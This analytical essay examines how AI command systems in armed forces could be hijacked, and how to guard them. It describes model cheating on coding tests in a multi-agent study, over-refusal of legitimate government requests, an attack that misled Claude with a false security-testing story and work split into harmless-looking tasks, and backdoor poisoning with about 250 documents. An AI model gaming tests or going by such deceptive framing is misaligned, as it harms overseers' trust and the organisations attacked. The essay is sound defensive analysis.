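Attackers can mislead a model with a false account of whom it is working for, as well as with hidden instructions. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers, who it concluded were a Chinese state-sponsored group, had done this with Claude. The hackers told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm and that it was taking part in authorised defensive testing. They also divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless.

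Anthropic estimated that the model then did 80 to 90% of the work as the hackers tried to break into roughly thirty organisations, including scouting networks, finding weak points and collecting passwords. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the attempts succeeded. Claude also reported some stolen passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for about ten days, and closed the accounts as it found them.

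The hackers used their own accounts rather than taking over a model that was serving someone else. To do the same to an army, they would first need access, for example through a stolen login. But the case shows that a model trained to refuse such work will do it if the user tells a convincing enough story. People fall for similar stories, as conscripts did in Turkey's coup attempt when they were told they were on an exercise. Those conscripts could see the crowds in the street and hear the president on someone's phone, whereas the model had little information except what the hackers gave it.

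Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that commanders should not rely on a model to restrain itself. He wants a separate mechanism outside the model to hold the authority to act, so that attackers cannot gain that authority by persuading the model. The system would pause before a dangerous action and abort if it received no authorisation. A simple check like this is easier to test than a language model, though attackers will try to hack it too. It also has to assess sequences of actions together, because a check that approved each of the hackers' small tasks separately would have allowed the whole break-in.

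### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning can begin years before an armed force chooses a model. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant documents there that create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in its input.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. They mixed 100, 250 or 500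 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish when the trigger was present and worked normally otherwise.

The attack worked on models of every size tested with 250 planted documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so if the attack had required a fixed share of the training text, it would have taken over 5,000 documents to attack the largest model instead of 250. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of that model's training text. The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks.

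A headquarters that received gibberish would immediately recognise it as a breakdown. Making a model issue plausible but false orders is more complicated, and the experiments don't show how many documents it would take. The models tested were also much smaller than those now in military use, and later safety training might weaken a backdoor. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) reports a result closer to a military danger, a poisoned model that misclassified security alerts. In a headquarters, such errors could conceal another intrusion.

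The attacker also has to get the trigger in front of the model at the right moment, perhaps in a radio message that he expects the other side to intercept. Until then, the model may behave normally. Suppose the trigger is three words in a fixed order, each from a list of 10,000. That allows a trillion possibilities, and testers trying a million a day would need about 2,700 years to try them all. They would do better to screen the training data or look for signs of a backdoor inside the model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research in which hidden behaviours survived standard safety measures, including deliberate attempts to provoke them.

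If a poisoned model reaches the force, every copy has the same backdoor. Models from different suppliers might share it too, if the companies collected the same poisoned web pages, so the Pentagon's move from one cleared supplier to eight may protect less against poisoning than it seems to. The nearest human equivalent is a military academy run by a faction, which can influence a whole generation of officers before any of them holds a command. But officers from the same academy differ from one another, and some would reveal the plot.

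### Stolen credentials and the US Army's prototype

An attacker with a stolen login doesn't need to tamper with the model, because the software works as intended for whoever is logged in. How much the attacker can do depends on the account's permissions, and the force's best chance of noticing the theft is a log of what each account has done.

In September 2025 an early version of the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, or NGC2, had neither limits nor logs. The system connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and the Army wants its AI to support "human decisions at machine speed", according to the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. The defence company Anduril had a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that Anduril boasted of having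 a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo on 5 September, which Stone quotes, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Chiulli added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all the data, so an intruder with one stolen login could have done the same, and no record would have shown the theft. Several applications from other companies also had serious vulnerabilities. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably gain lasting access to it undetected.

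Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, according to Reuters. Pomerleau reported in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army said it had mitigated several of the risks. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that engineers had fixed most problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*. By June 2026 the Army was confident enough to move beyond the prototype and chose Anduril, working with Palantir, to lead the system's shared data layer, according to Breaking Defense (2026). These assurances all come from the Army and its contractors, who have reasons to be optimistic. Even so, Chiulli found the flaws at the prototype stage, when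 an army should want to find them.

None of these flaws had much to do with AI. A human staff on the same network would have been just as exposed to a thief who sent orders from a colonel's account, so it would be wrong to count the flaws only against the AI system. AI does make a difference when an order arrives. An officer who gets an odd order from that account may call the colonel, but software will make a similar check only if its designers have built one in, and a team hurrying to finish a prototype may leave that for later.

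### The supplier's updates

An attacker who controls a supplier's updates can reach every customer who installs them. In 2020, hackers working for Russian intelligence put malicious code into updates from SolarWinds, a company whose software manages computer networks. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The hackers then broke into a much smaller number, including nine US federal agencies. The updates first went out in March, and nobody exposed the operation until December.

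SolarWinds was a victim of that attack, whereas in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government suspected that the supplier itself might carry out sabotage. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for most purposes, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon insisted that it be allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to wage war without people and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products the next day. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

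The Pentagon argued that no company should have a veto over military operations. In the memo that justified the designation, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said in court papers that the company had wanted officials to call it whenever they needed an exception to its limits. Anthropic replied that its limits existed only in the contract and that it had no technical way to enforce them.

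According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. During the case, the government dropped its claim about interference in mid-operation and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned new version.

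The narrower fear is technically reasonable, since ordinary tests can miss a backdoor, but it applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and Judge Rita Lin observed that many defence software companies could hide unwanted functions in an update. In the government's view, Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it could no longer be trusted.

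Whether distrust is enough depends on the legal meaning of "supply chain risk", and Hegseth had used two laws. The older one, from 2010, defines it as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. Lin ruled on 27 August that Congress had meant covert acts such as planting malicious code. Arguing openly about a contract is not a covert act, and she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

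The other law, from 2018, is worded more broadly, covering manipulation by any person. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. They disagreed about how much evidence the government needs before it acts on a fear of sabotage.

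Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in the government's favour since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

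Changing suppliers does not remove the risk of malicious updates. The Pentagon now depends on the honesty and security of other companies, any of which could be hacked as SolarWinds was. Even a ban can leave gaps. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records that government lawyers said in the California case that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system.

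Careful testing would help with any supplier, but it takes time and money. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a presidential memorandum in June repeated the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models and called for reliable, controllable AI, but it named no office to ensure this and directed no money to the work. A force could limit the damage from a bad update by installing each new version in one group first while the others kept running the old one. This would not help against a backdoor that stayed inactive until every group had switched.

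Keeping the supplier out also means it can't help detect attacks. Anthropic caught the hackers of 2025 because it could see suspicious activity on its own service. It cannot see what happens on the Pentagon's networks, so if someone misleads a model there, the Pentagon has to notice on its own.

### Does complexity make hijacking inevitable?

The philosopher Michał Klincewicz (2015) argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* that a machine good enough to replace soldiers will always be dangerously easy to hack. To behave well in battle, it must work out which of countless facts matter and when to stop considering the rest, which philosophers call the frame problem. It must also recognise what it sees, for example by telling a disguised fighter from a civilian. Klincewicz thinks that only enormously complex software could do this, and more complex programs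 tend to have more bugs for hackers to exploit. He concludes that the sophistication a machine needs to obey the laws of war also exposes it to hijacking, and that armies should never deploy such weapons.

He thinks firewalls and better security procedures will fail because a determined attacker can get into any computer. He also considers cutting the weapon off from all communication, which would work, but then nobody could redirect it when the battle changed. A command system can't be cut off this way, since its whole purpose is to receive reports and send orders.

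Klincewicz was right that capable machines would have security holes, but many of them are not where he expected. His example is a classic programming error, in which incoming data overflows the memory set aside for it and the machine ends up running a hacker's commands. The program that runs a language model can be fairly short, and most of the complexity is in billions of learned numbers. Prompt injection and poisoning exploit how the model learned from text, so they would work even if the program had no errors. The main NGC2 flaws, missing logs and missing access limits, were cruder and can undermine a simple system as easily as a complex one.

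Showing that a system is hackable also falls well short of showing that it is "critically" hackable. One exposed password matters more than a thousand bugs that no outsider can reach. Defenders can find and fix bugs, increasingly with AI, and according to Lin's order, Anthropic has made its Mythos model available for defensive security work. Klincewicz's historical evidence is also mixed. He points out that militants in Iraq intercepted and recorded video from American Predator drones. That was a serious leak, but the militants were not steering the drones.

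Klincewicz's argument is weakest in its comparison of machines with humans. He weighs hacked machines against soldiers who break the laws of war under stress, and he admits in a note that his assumption that the machines would do more harm needs a fuller defence. In *Autonomous weapon systems, asymmetrical warfare, and myths* (2018) he grants that religions, ideologies and brainwashing can "hack" soldiers too. He also grants that nobody has enough data on autonomous weapons to calculate the risk, so he relies on analogies with earlier weapons. Human command chains can be subverted without any software bug, as when the Turkish coup plotters of 2016 got hold of fighter jets. His argument is a good reason to assume that someone will eventually break into an AI command system, and so to limit what the intruder could do with it, but it does not show that a human chain would be safer.

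### Would a reasoning machine refuse?

Kyle Bogosian, who served in an artillery unit, takes the opposite view of hacking in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, though he does not discuss Klincewicz by name. For the near future, he argues that armies already depend on electronics that someone could hack. Changing the coordinates in a guided bomb would be enough to kill many civilians, yet this rarely happens, because military equipment is well protected and hard to reach. His bolder claim is that it would be foolish to expect a simple hack to work on later machines that reason as well as people. He thinks a machine that can reason about military rules and its own duties would probably be as sceptical of strange orders as a soldier is.

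Attack rates measured on commercial models probably overstate the danger to a well-run command system, because an enemy has a much harder time reaching a classified network than a public chatbot. But military systems are not always well protected, and NGC2 at first was not. Commercial models also reach the armed forces already trained on public text, and securing a base cannot undo that training.

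The campaign of November 2025 is a better test of the bolder claim. Claude's training made it somewhat resistant, or the hackers would not have needed a cover story. That resistance depended on the request looking wrong, and the cover story made it look right. Bogosian's comparison with soldiers is fairer than it may seem, because a good cover story works on soldiers too. But an attacker has to succeed more often against human forces. The Turkish plotters had to mislead or win over many separate units, and most stayed out, whereas a story that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the rest.

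Scepticism is also useless against an attacker who doesn't need to persuade the machine. Someone with an administrator's login may be able to replace the model, change its standing instructions, or alter its orders after it has issued them. A poisoned update can remove the scepticism. An enemy can also corrupt a soldier's judgement, but that takes longer and works on only one soldier at a time.

A machine that readily refuses strange orders would also refuse some genuine ones, since real orders in war are often strange. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its legitimate requests, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this. A command system that did the same during a river crossing could lose the bridge. Whether a machine should refuse a genuine order because it is unlawful is a separate question.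 Checking who sent an order is a safer way to catch forgeries than judging whether the order sounds odd. Software has an advantage here because it can verify the key on every order, including the thousandth of the night, which a tired officer might approve without checking.

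## Working out how far a corrupted order travels

A bribed general and a hijacked machine do most of their harm through the units below them, so the damage depends on how many of those units obey. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that automation removes the main current limit on this damage. The research organisation Forethought published the article in October.

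### From obedience to a single point of failure

Torges starts by explaining that the person at the top of an army controls it only because each subordinate accepts orders and passes on faithful, more detailed versions of them. If subordinates all followed their own wishes, the units would work against each other.

Soldiers still keep a little independence. They may question an order that doesn't fit what they can see, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly criminal. Torges calls this a safety valve, because a corrupted commander does not automatically corrupt everyone below.

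Machines could replace, one level at a time, the people who might refuse a corrupted order. First, a drone wingman replaces a pilot who might have hesitated. Then a lead machine replaces the officer who divides a goal, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, among the drones. Torges sees no reason in principle why this could not continue until the only human left is the one at the top. If the machines are perfectly loyal, a corrupted order from the top would then reach the weapons without resistance. A foreign hacker, a general planning a coup or a misaligned AI system (one pursuing aims its makers did not intend) would need to control only the top position.

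The danger grows well before that point, because it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force. Suppose that the top commander of the example force of 1,000 crews wants half of them for a coup, and that nobody joins without being won over. The commander needs 500 crews, the 50 team commanders above them and 5 group commanders. If each person approached has a 5% chance of reporting it, automation changes the odds as follows:

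| Levels automated | People to win over | Chance that nobody reports the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 555 | Practically zero |
| Crews | 55 | 6% |
| Crews and teams | 5 | 77% |
| Crews, teams and groups | 0 | 100% |

These illustrative figures make the human chain look more secure than it is, since plotters can deceive people instead of recruiting them, as officers did with conscripts in Turkey in 2016. But even deception takes some cooperation from the officers between the plotters and the people they deceive. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders who replace their personnel with loyal AI no longer need human supporters.

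In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that rogue AI will overthrow governments by force and thinks seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He still considers poorly controlled military AI a large and present threat. His doubts apply more to a misaligned AI than to a general, who already holds lawful command and only needs the machines to keep obeying.

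Perfect loyalty is the premise most open to question. Today's language models refuse some requests, and their developers can train them to refuse more or fewer. So it matters how much protection a machine's refusal would give compared with a soldier's.

### Three decisions or one

In the example force, the group commander, the team commander and the crew must each decide to follow an order from the top before the crew acts on it. Suppose each refuses a corrupted order with probability 0.2, whatever the others do. The chance that a given crew acts is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so on average 512 of the 1,000 crews carry out the order.

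If every node instead runs the same model and all copies judge alike, there is an 80% chance that all 1,000 crews act and a 20% chance that none do, for an average of 800. This is higher than the human average, even though each machine is as likely to refuse as each person, because repeating the same check three times stops less than three independent checks do. The model would have to refuse 49% of the time to match the human average.

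Human refusals are not really independent, because people are more likely to refuse when they see others do so. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the maximum. When two other people, secretly working for Milgram, refused in front of the volunteer, only 4 of 40 went that far. Soldiers may also obey an order they think is wrong because they fear prison, or stop fighting because they fear death. A contributor to *postmodern warfare*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that fear evolved partly as a signal to stop, and worries that leaders will build AI without a substitute for it.

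A simple model of this has everyone react to the same events. Suppose half the time the order looks routine, or refusal looks too dangerous, and everybody obeys. The other half of the time, something makes the order look wrong, such as a senior general denouncing it on television, and each person refuses with probability 0.4. The average person still refuses 20% of the time, but all 1,000 crews act in half the cases and about 216 act in the rest, for an average of 608.

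How much this matters depends on how many crews the attacker needs:

| Crews needed | Chance of getting them if people refuse independently | If people react to the same events | If every node runs one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99% | 54% | 80% |
| 500 | 58% | 50% | 80% |
| 700 | 0.4% | 50% | 80% |

Independent refusal protects very well against an attacker who needs most of the force, but is almost useless against one who needs less than a third of it. In the 300-crew case, the single model does better than independent people because one refusal stops everything. Torges's argument is therefore strongest for a takeover of a whole country. A massacre or the seizure of a parliament may need only a few hundred soldiers, and human chains of command often supply that many.

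Much of the human advantage depends on people deciding independently. In this example, an attacker who needs 700 crews gets them once in about 250 attempts if the crews decide independently, but half the time if they react to the same broadcast or the same fear. The machine chain is still worse in that case, but the gap is much smaller.

The all-or-nothing assumption about machines also needs checking. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) provides some evidence from 420 teams of three AI agents running the same model. Every agent got a programming task it could not complete honestly, because one of the five tests contradicted the written instructions. The researchers told the agents that three earlier attempts had failed. A scripted fourth teammate then said it had cheated, said it had reported the problem, or stayed silent.

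Copies of the same model often behaved identically. Across all conditions, none of the 360 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated, while all 180 running GPT-5.6 Sol did, as did nearly all those running Gemini 3.6 Flash. Copies of the other three models varied. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time when its teammate was silent, 98% after a teammate admitted cheating, and 45% after one reported the problem honestly. Like Milgram's volunteers, these agents followed the example of others, but only if the message arrived before they had made their choice.

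Nobody ordered these agents to cheat, and faking a test result is very different from carrying out an unlawful attack, so the rates cannot be used to estimate how often models would refuse military orders. They do suggest that an armed force could end up with a model that always refuses a certain kind of request or one that never does. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call the reliance on shared models "algorithmic monoculture" and warn that it removes the variety of thinking that helps people catch errors.

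Copies may also judge the same operation differently because they have different information. The copy that directs the whole force might recognise a coup, while the copy that directs one team receives only an instruction to park four vehicles beside a bridge. If every lower-level order looks harmless, only the top copy has a real chance to refuse, and an attacker who controls that copy faces no other check. Human crews can also be given orders that look harmless, but when they arrive they can see that they are outside parliament and question the order.

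Corruption can also travel up the chain. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) warns that errors from flawed or manipulated models could spread across connected systems, so that a small mistake near the bottom has large effects on decisions above. The best-known case of a person stopping a false report is that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on as an attack. Petrov had one alarm to consider and some time to doubt it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation asks what he would have done if a modern AI system had shown him dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

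### How often soldiers refuse unlawful orders

The law gives soldiers a right, and sometimes a duty, to refuse orders, but only within narrow limits. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime under orders escapes blame only if the law obliged him to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. US military law presumes that orders are lawful, except patently illegal ones, such as an order to commit a crime.

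"Manifestly" means the illegality is obvious without a lawyer. An order to shoot prisoners qualifies. An order to bomb a factory that may supply the enemy usually doesn't, because its legality depends on intelligence the pilot hasn't seen. A soldier who refuses a doubtful order and turns out to be wrong risks prison, while one who obeys it usually goes unpunished. The rule therefore leaves most bad orders in force, including foolish ones that break no law.

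There seems to be no reliable count of how often soldiers use this exception. Many refusals would be hard to count, because an officer can claim that his radio failed or carry out an order so slowly that it no longer matters. Historical cases suggest that open refusal is uncommon and can save some people but not everyone.

In October 1956, Israeli border police received orders to shoot villagers who broke a curfew, including people coming home from work who had not heard about it. In Kafr Qasim they killed nearly fifty people. Officers in several nearby villages had the same orders but let people go home. An Israeli court later ruled that a manifestly unlawful order has a "black flag" flying over it. The officers' responses were close to what the calculation for independent people predicts, because they judged the same order differently and one unit's obedience was enough to cause a massacre.

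At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. A few soldiers refused to shoot, but the killing continued for hours. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot from outside the company on the ground, landed to protect some of the villagers and reported what he had seen. He may have found it easier to object because he didn't depend on those soldiers for his safety.

Such cases probably make soldiers look more obedient than they are, because when everyone quietly ignores a criminal order, there is no massacre for historians to study. But the cases also show that refusal is an unreliable safeguard, since soldiers obeyed orders that were about as obviously illegal as an order can be.

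### People and AI models told to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few direct comparisons of people and machines given the same unethical instructions. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent on how to report ten die rolls. Each report earned its value in cents, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, and nobody stopped the agent from lying. The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, and later to three other models. The human agents earned more for following them.

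People and machines nearly always obeyed instructions to be honest. They differed when told to cheat fully by reporting a six every time. In the follow-up tests, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of these instructions, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Many of the people refused and reported honestly, although it cost them money.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax on earnings, which went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. The models became more reluctant but still usually complied. Across both tasks, Köbis and colleagues report that people complied with requests for full cheating roughly 25% to 40% of the time, and machines 60% to 95%.

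These rates cannot be right for armies. If each of three people in a chain had only a 25% to 40% chance of obeying, between 2% and 6% of crews would carry out a criminal order, and far fewer such orders would have been carried out in past wars. The volunteers were refusing a stranger with only a few cents at stake, no officer in the room and no threat of prison. Soldiers should feel more moral resistance to an order to kill than the volunteers felt to misreporting a die, but they are also under far more pressure to obey. The experiment shows that people sometimes refuse even when they lose a little by it, but it gives little idea of how often soldiers would refuse.

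The machine rates are out of date because all four models are now several generations old. The coding results that Ozer and colleagues obtained in 2026 range from 0% to 100%, so a single figure for "machines" is meaningless. The results of the guardrail tests by Köbis and colleagues are more likely to remain valid. A general reminder that dishonesty is wrong had little effect on three of the four models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best. An army that relied on such bans would have to anticipate each kind of abuse and prevent the person giving the orders from deleting the ban.

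Two other experiments in the same study may matter more for AI command, because they tested how the form of an instruction affects the honesty of the person giving it. When participants reported the die rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to write exact rules for a machine, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", the share fell to about 15%. People seem to find it easier to ask for cheating when a machine works out the details.

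An AI command system also takes a goal and works out the details. A general who would never write "shell the hospital" might tell the software to take the town by morning with as few troops lost as possible, and not ask how. A human staff officer would have to write the order to shell the hospital, and might object. An AI command system raises that objection only if its designers have required it to. A corrupted order may therefore begin with a lawful but careless goal, without any hacker or traitor.

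### Authentication, limited reach and consent

Nuclear forces have long had to guard against a few people misusing overwhelming power, and Torges draws on their safeguards. He groups them under integrity of command, containment and soundness of command.

Integrity of command means the force acts only on genuine orders. Codes authenticate US launch orders, and many US nuclear weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that disable the weapon until someone enters the right code. A crew that steals such a weapon, or decides to start a war by itself, cannot use it without that code. A drone can do the equivalent by checking the cryptographic signature on each order and ignoring any order whose signature fails the check.

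AI in the middle of the chain makes this harder. The software at group level writes new orders, so a valid signature proves that the group's software sent an order, but not that the order serves the top commander's goal. Designers could attach the original signed goal to every order, with its limits on place, time and force. In the river example, a crew's computer could then reject an instruction to drive to the capital, because the signed goal covers only ten sectors of riverbank for three days. The computer only has to compare places and times, without interpreting politics or law. The check fails if the attacker can sign a new goal at the top of the chain.

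Containment limits what one compromised node can do. A nuclear submarine's crew can misuse at most the missiles on board, because it doesn't control the rest of the fleet. In the example force, each group could have its own keys, so that an attacker who hijacked one group commander would reach only that group's 100 crews. Limiting the top node's reach is harder, since somebody has to direct the whole force. A state could divide its forces between separate lines of command, though this would make coordination somewhat harder. Torges also warns against a weakness that all the parts share, which is an argument for using different AI models.

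Soundness of command is a check on the order itself, even when the order is genuine. It can take the form of refusal by subordinates or of the two-person rule, which requires two people to carry out an order. According to *Nuclear Launch Authority*, the rule applies to US missile, submarine and bomber crews. In the missile force, the launch controls are also too far apart for one person to operate alone, and a launch normally takes commands from two separate control centres.

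A rough calculation shows how much shared consent reduces the risk that a corrupted order is carried out, and how much it raises the risk that a legitimate one is blocked. It assumes that each commander has a 1% chance of having been turned and a 5% chance of being out of contact when the order is needed, and that these chances are independent.

| Consent required | Chance that turned commanders can order an attack | Chance that enough commanders are in contact |
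|---|---|---|
| One commander | 1% | 95% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 90% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 99% |

Requiring two commanders to both approve an order makes it much harder to corrupt but doubles the chance that a genuine order fails to go through. Requiring approval from any two of three commanders is better than relying on one in both respects. This holds only if the commanders are independent, since three friends from the same faction would provide little more protection than one. The three should also check the request through separate sources, because a forged report could otherwise deceive them all.

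Nuclear forces do not apply this principle consistently. *Nuclear Launch Authority* notes that the US president alone can authorise nuclear use. The defence secretary helps to transmit the order but has no veto. So the two-person rule restrains a lieutenant in a missile silo more than it restrains the president. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* describes a declaration in which Nobel laureates ask all nuclear states to extend the rule to any decision to use nuclear force. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement keeps AI from making the decision but does not specify how many humans must approve it.

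### Could an enemy paralyse a force that can refuse?

If machines can refuse orders, an enemy will try to make them refuse good ones. He might plant reports that a column of tanks is a convoy of refugees, or forge a court ruling that the war is illegal. If every unit runs the same model, one such trick may stop them all at once.

To reverse the earlier calculation, suppose the order is genuine and an enemy's lie makes each person, or the one shared model, refuse it with probability 0.2. If holding the river takes 300 crews, a chain of independent people supplies them 99% of the time and the single model 80% of the time. The objection is therefore a good one for forces that need only part of their strength to avoid defeat. If holding the river takes 700 crews, the human chain almost never supplies them, while the single model still does 80% of the time.

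Taking away the ability to refuse would still leave the system open to subversion. An enemy who can get a lie into its reports may be able to use the same route to make it issue false orders, and a machine that never refuses would carry them out. A force that is paralyzed might lose the bridge, but one under enemy control might also shell its own side.

Designers can make refusal harder to exploit by limiting it to a short list of actions, such as entering the capital or attacking the country's own forces. The machine would pause only the order concerned and request confirmation from a second authority, while units kept defending themselves and following their earlier orders. An enemy could then cause delays of some minutes at a few sensitive points but could not disable the force. The enemy might still trigger so many confirmation requests that tired officers approved them without reading,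 so the list has to stay short.

Deciding whether a machine should judge the law for itself is harder. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical general who commands an army corps of autonomous vehicles and drones. The general tells the corps's AI that foreign spies have compromised the government and orders it to secure the Capitol, the White House and the Pentagon. A machine trained on military law could recognise this as a probable coup. In a second version, the general produces a genuine memo saying that the deployment is lawful. It comes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch. The AI finds the reasoning unsound but does not know that the office's new head is an associate of the general.

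If the machine always defers to the legal memo, anyone who gains control of one legal office can use the corps. If it overrules the memo, its reading of the law replaces that of the responsible officials, and a training error could disable the army during a real insurrection. The law could avoid part of this dilemma by requiring two bodies with separately chosen leaders to confirm any deployment of autonomous forces inside the country. The machine would then check two signatures, which it can do reliably, instead of settling a constitutional dispute.

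In Davidson's hardest case, an AI receives a lawful, properly authorised order to connect a fully automated military to one terminal. Thousands of officers had each controlled part of the force, but anyone who stole access to the terminal could now direct all of it. An AI that refuses only illegal orders would help to build the terminal. Legislators would have to limit beforehand how much of the force one terminal can control, because each step towards a single terminal may look like a sensible improvement in coordination.

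### Why commanders resist checks on themselves

Commanders have good reasons to want authentication and containment, which stop other people from taking over their forces. Soundness of command usually needs the commander's agreement, but Torges expects commanders to resist it because it restrains them. American presidents' sole authority over nuclear weapons fits his view. So does China's system, in which only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The Pentagon's insistence that it be allowed to use Claude for all lawful purposes shows a similar reluctance to let anyone else set limits, though a private supplier has a much weaker claim to a veto than a court or a legislature.

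People can resist requiring a second signature without having bad motives. A second signature takes time, and the second signer may be asleep, dead or working for the enemy. A commander who answers for a defeat will not want to explain that a colleague withheld consent for an hour. Military competition adds to the resistance, because a country that requires two approvals may fear a rival that requires one.

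Some of the resistance comes from worse motives. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants could choose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A leader who plans to break the law has the same incentive to choose a model that never objects.

Torges may be too confident that commanders welcome the other safeguards. A general who has to launch in time can see a lock that protects the president's control as an obstacle. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the US Air Force kept the unlock codes of its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years, which made the locks useless. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, officers disabled a safeguard against unauthorised launch because they worried more about failing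 to launch when ordered.

Commanders may accept a consent requirement more readily if it is presented as protection against impersonation. Someone with a general's login or a convincing copy of his voice can give any order that the general could give alone. If large or irreversible orders need a second person's signature, the impostor has to deceive or rob two people. The general gives up some freedom of action, but an enemy can no longer turn the whole force against him by impersonating him alone.

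## Estimating breakdowns that no enemy causes

Commanders also give bad orders when nobody has bribed, hacked or deceived them. An officer can misread a screen after a night without sleep, and a program can mistake an aircraft for a missile. Human and machine errors are hard to count separately because officers and machines now share most of the work, and investigators have to decide afterwards which was at fault.

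### Fatigue, drink and illness

Fatigue affects almost everyone in a long battle. Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid found in 1997 that people who had been awake for 24 hours did about as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.10%, which is above the driving limit in most countries. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. US accident investigators found that the bridge team had averaged about five hours of sleep in the previous day. They also blamed poor training and confusing touch-screen steering controls, so better-rested sailors might still have crashed.

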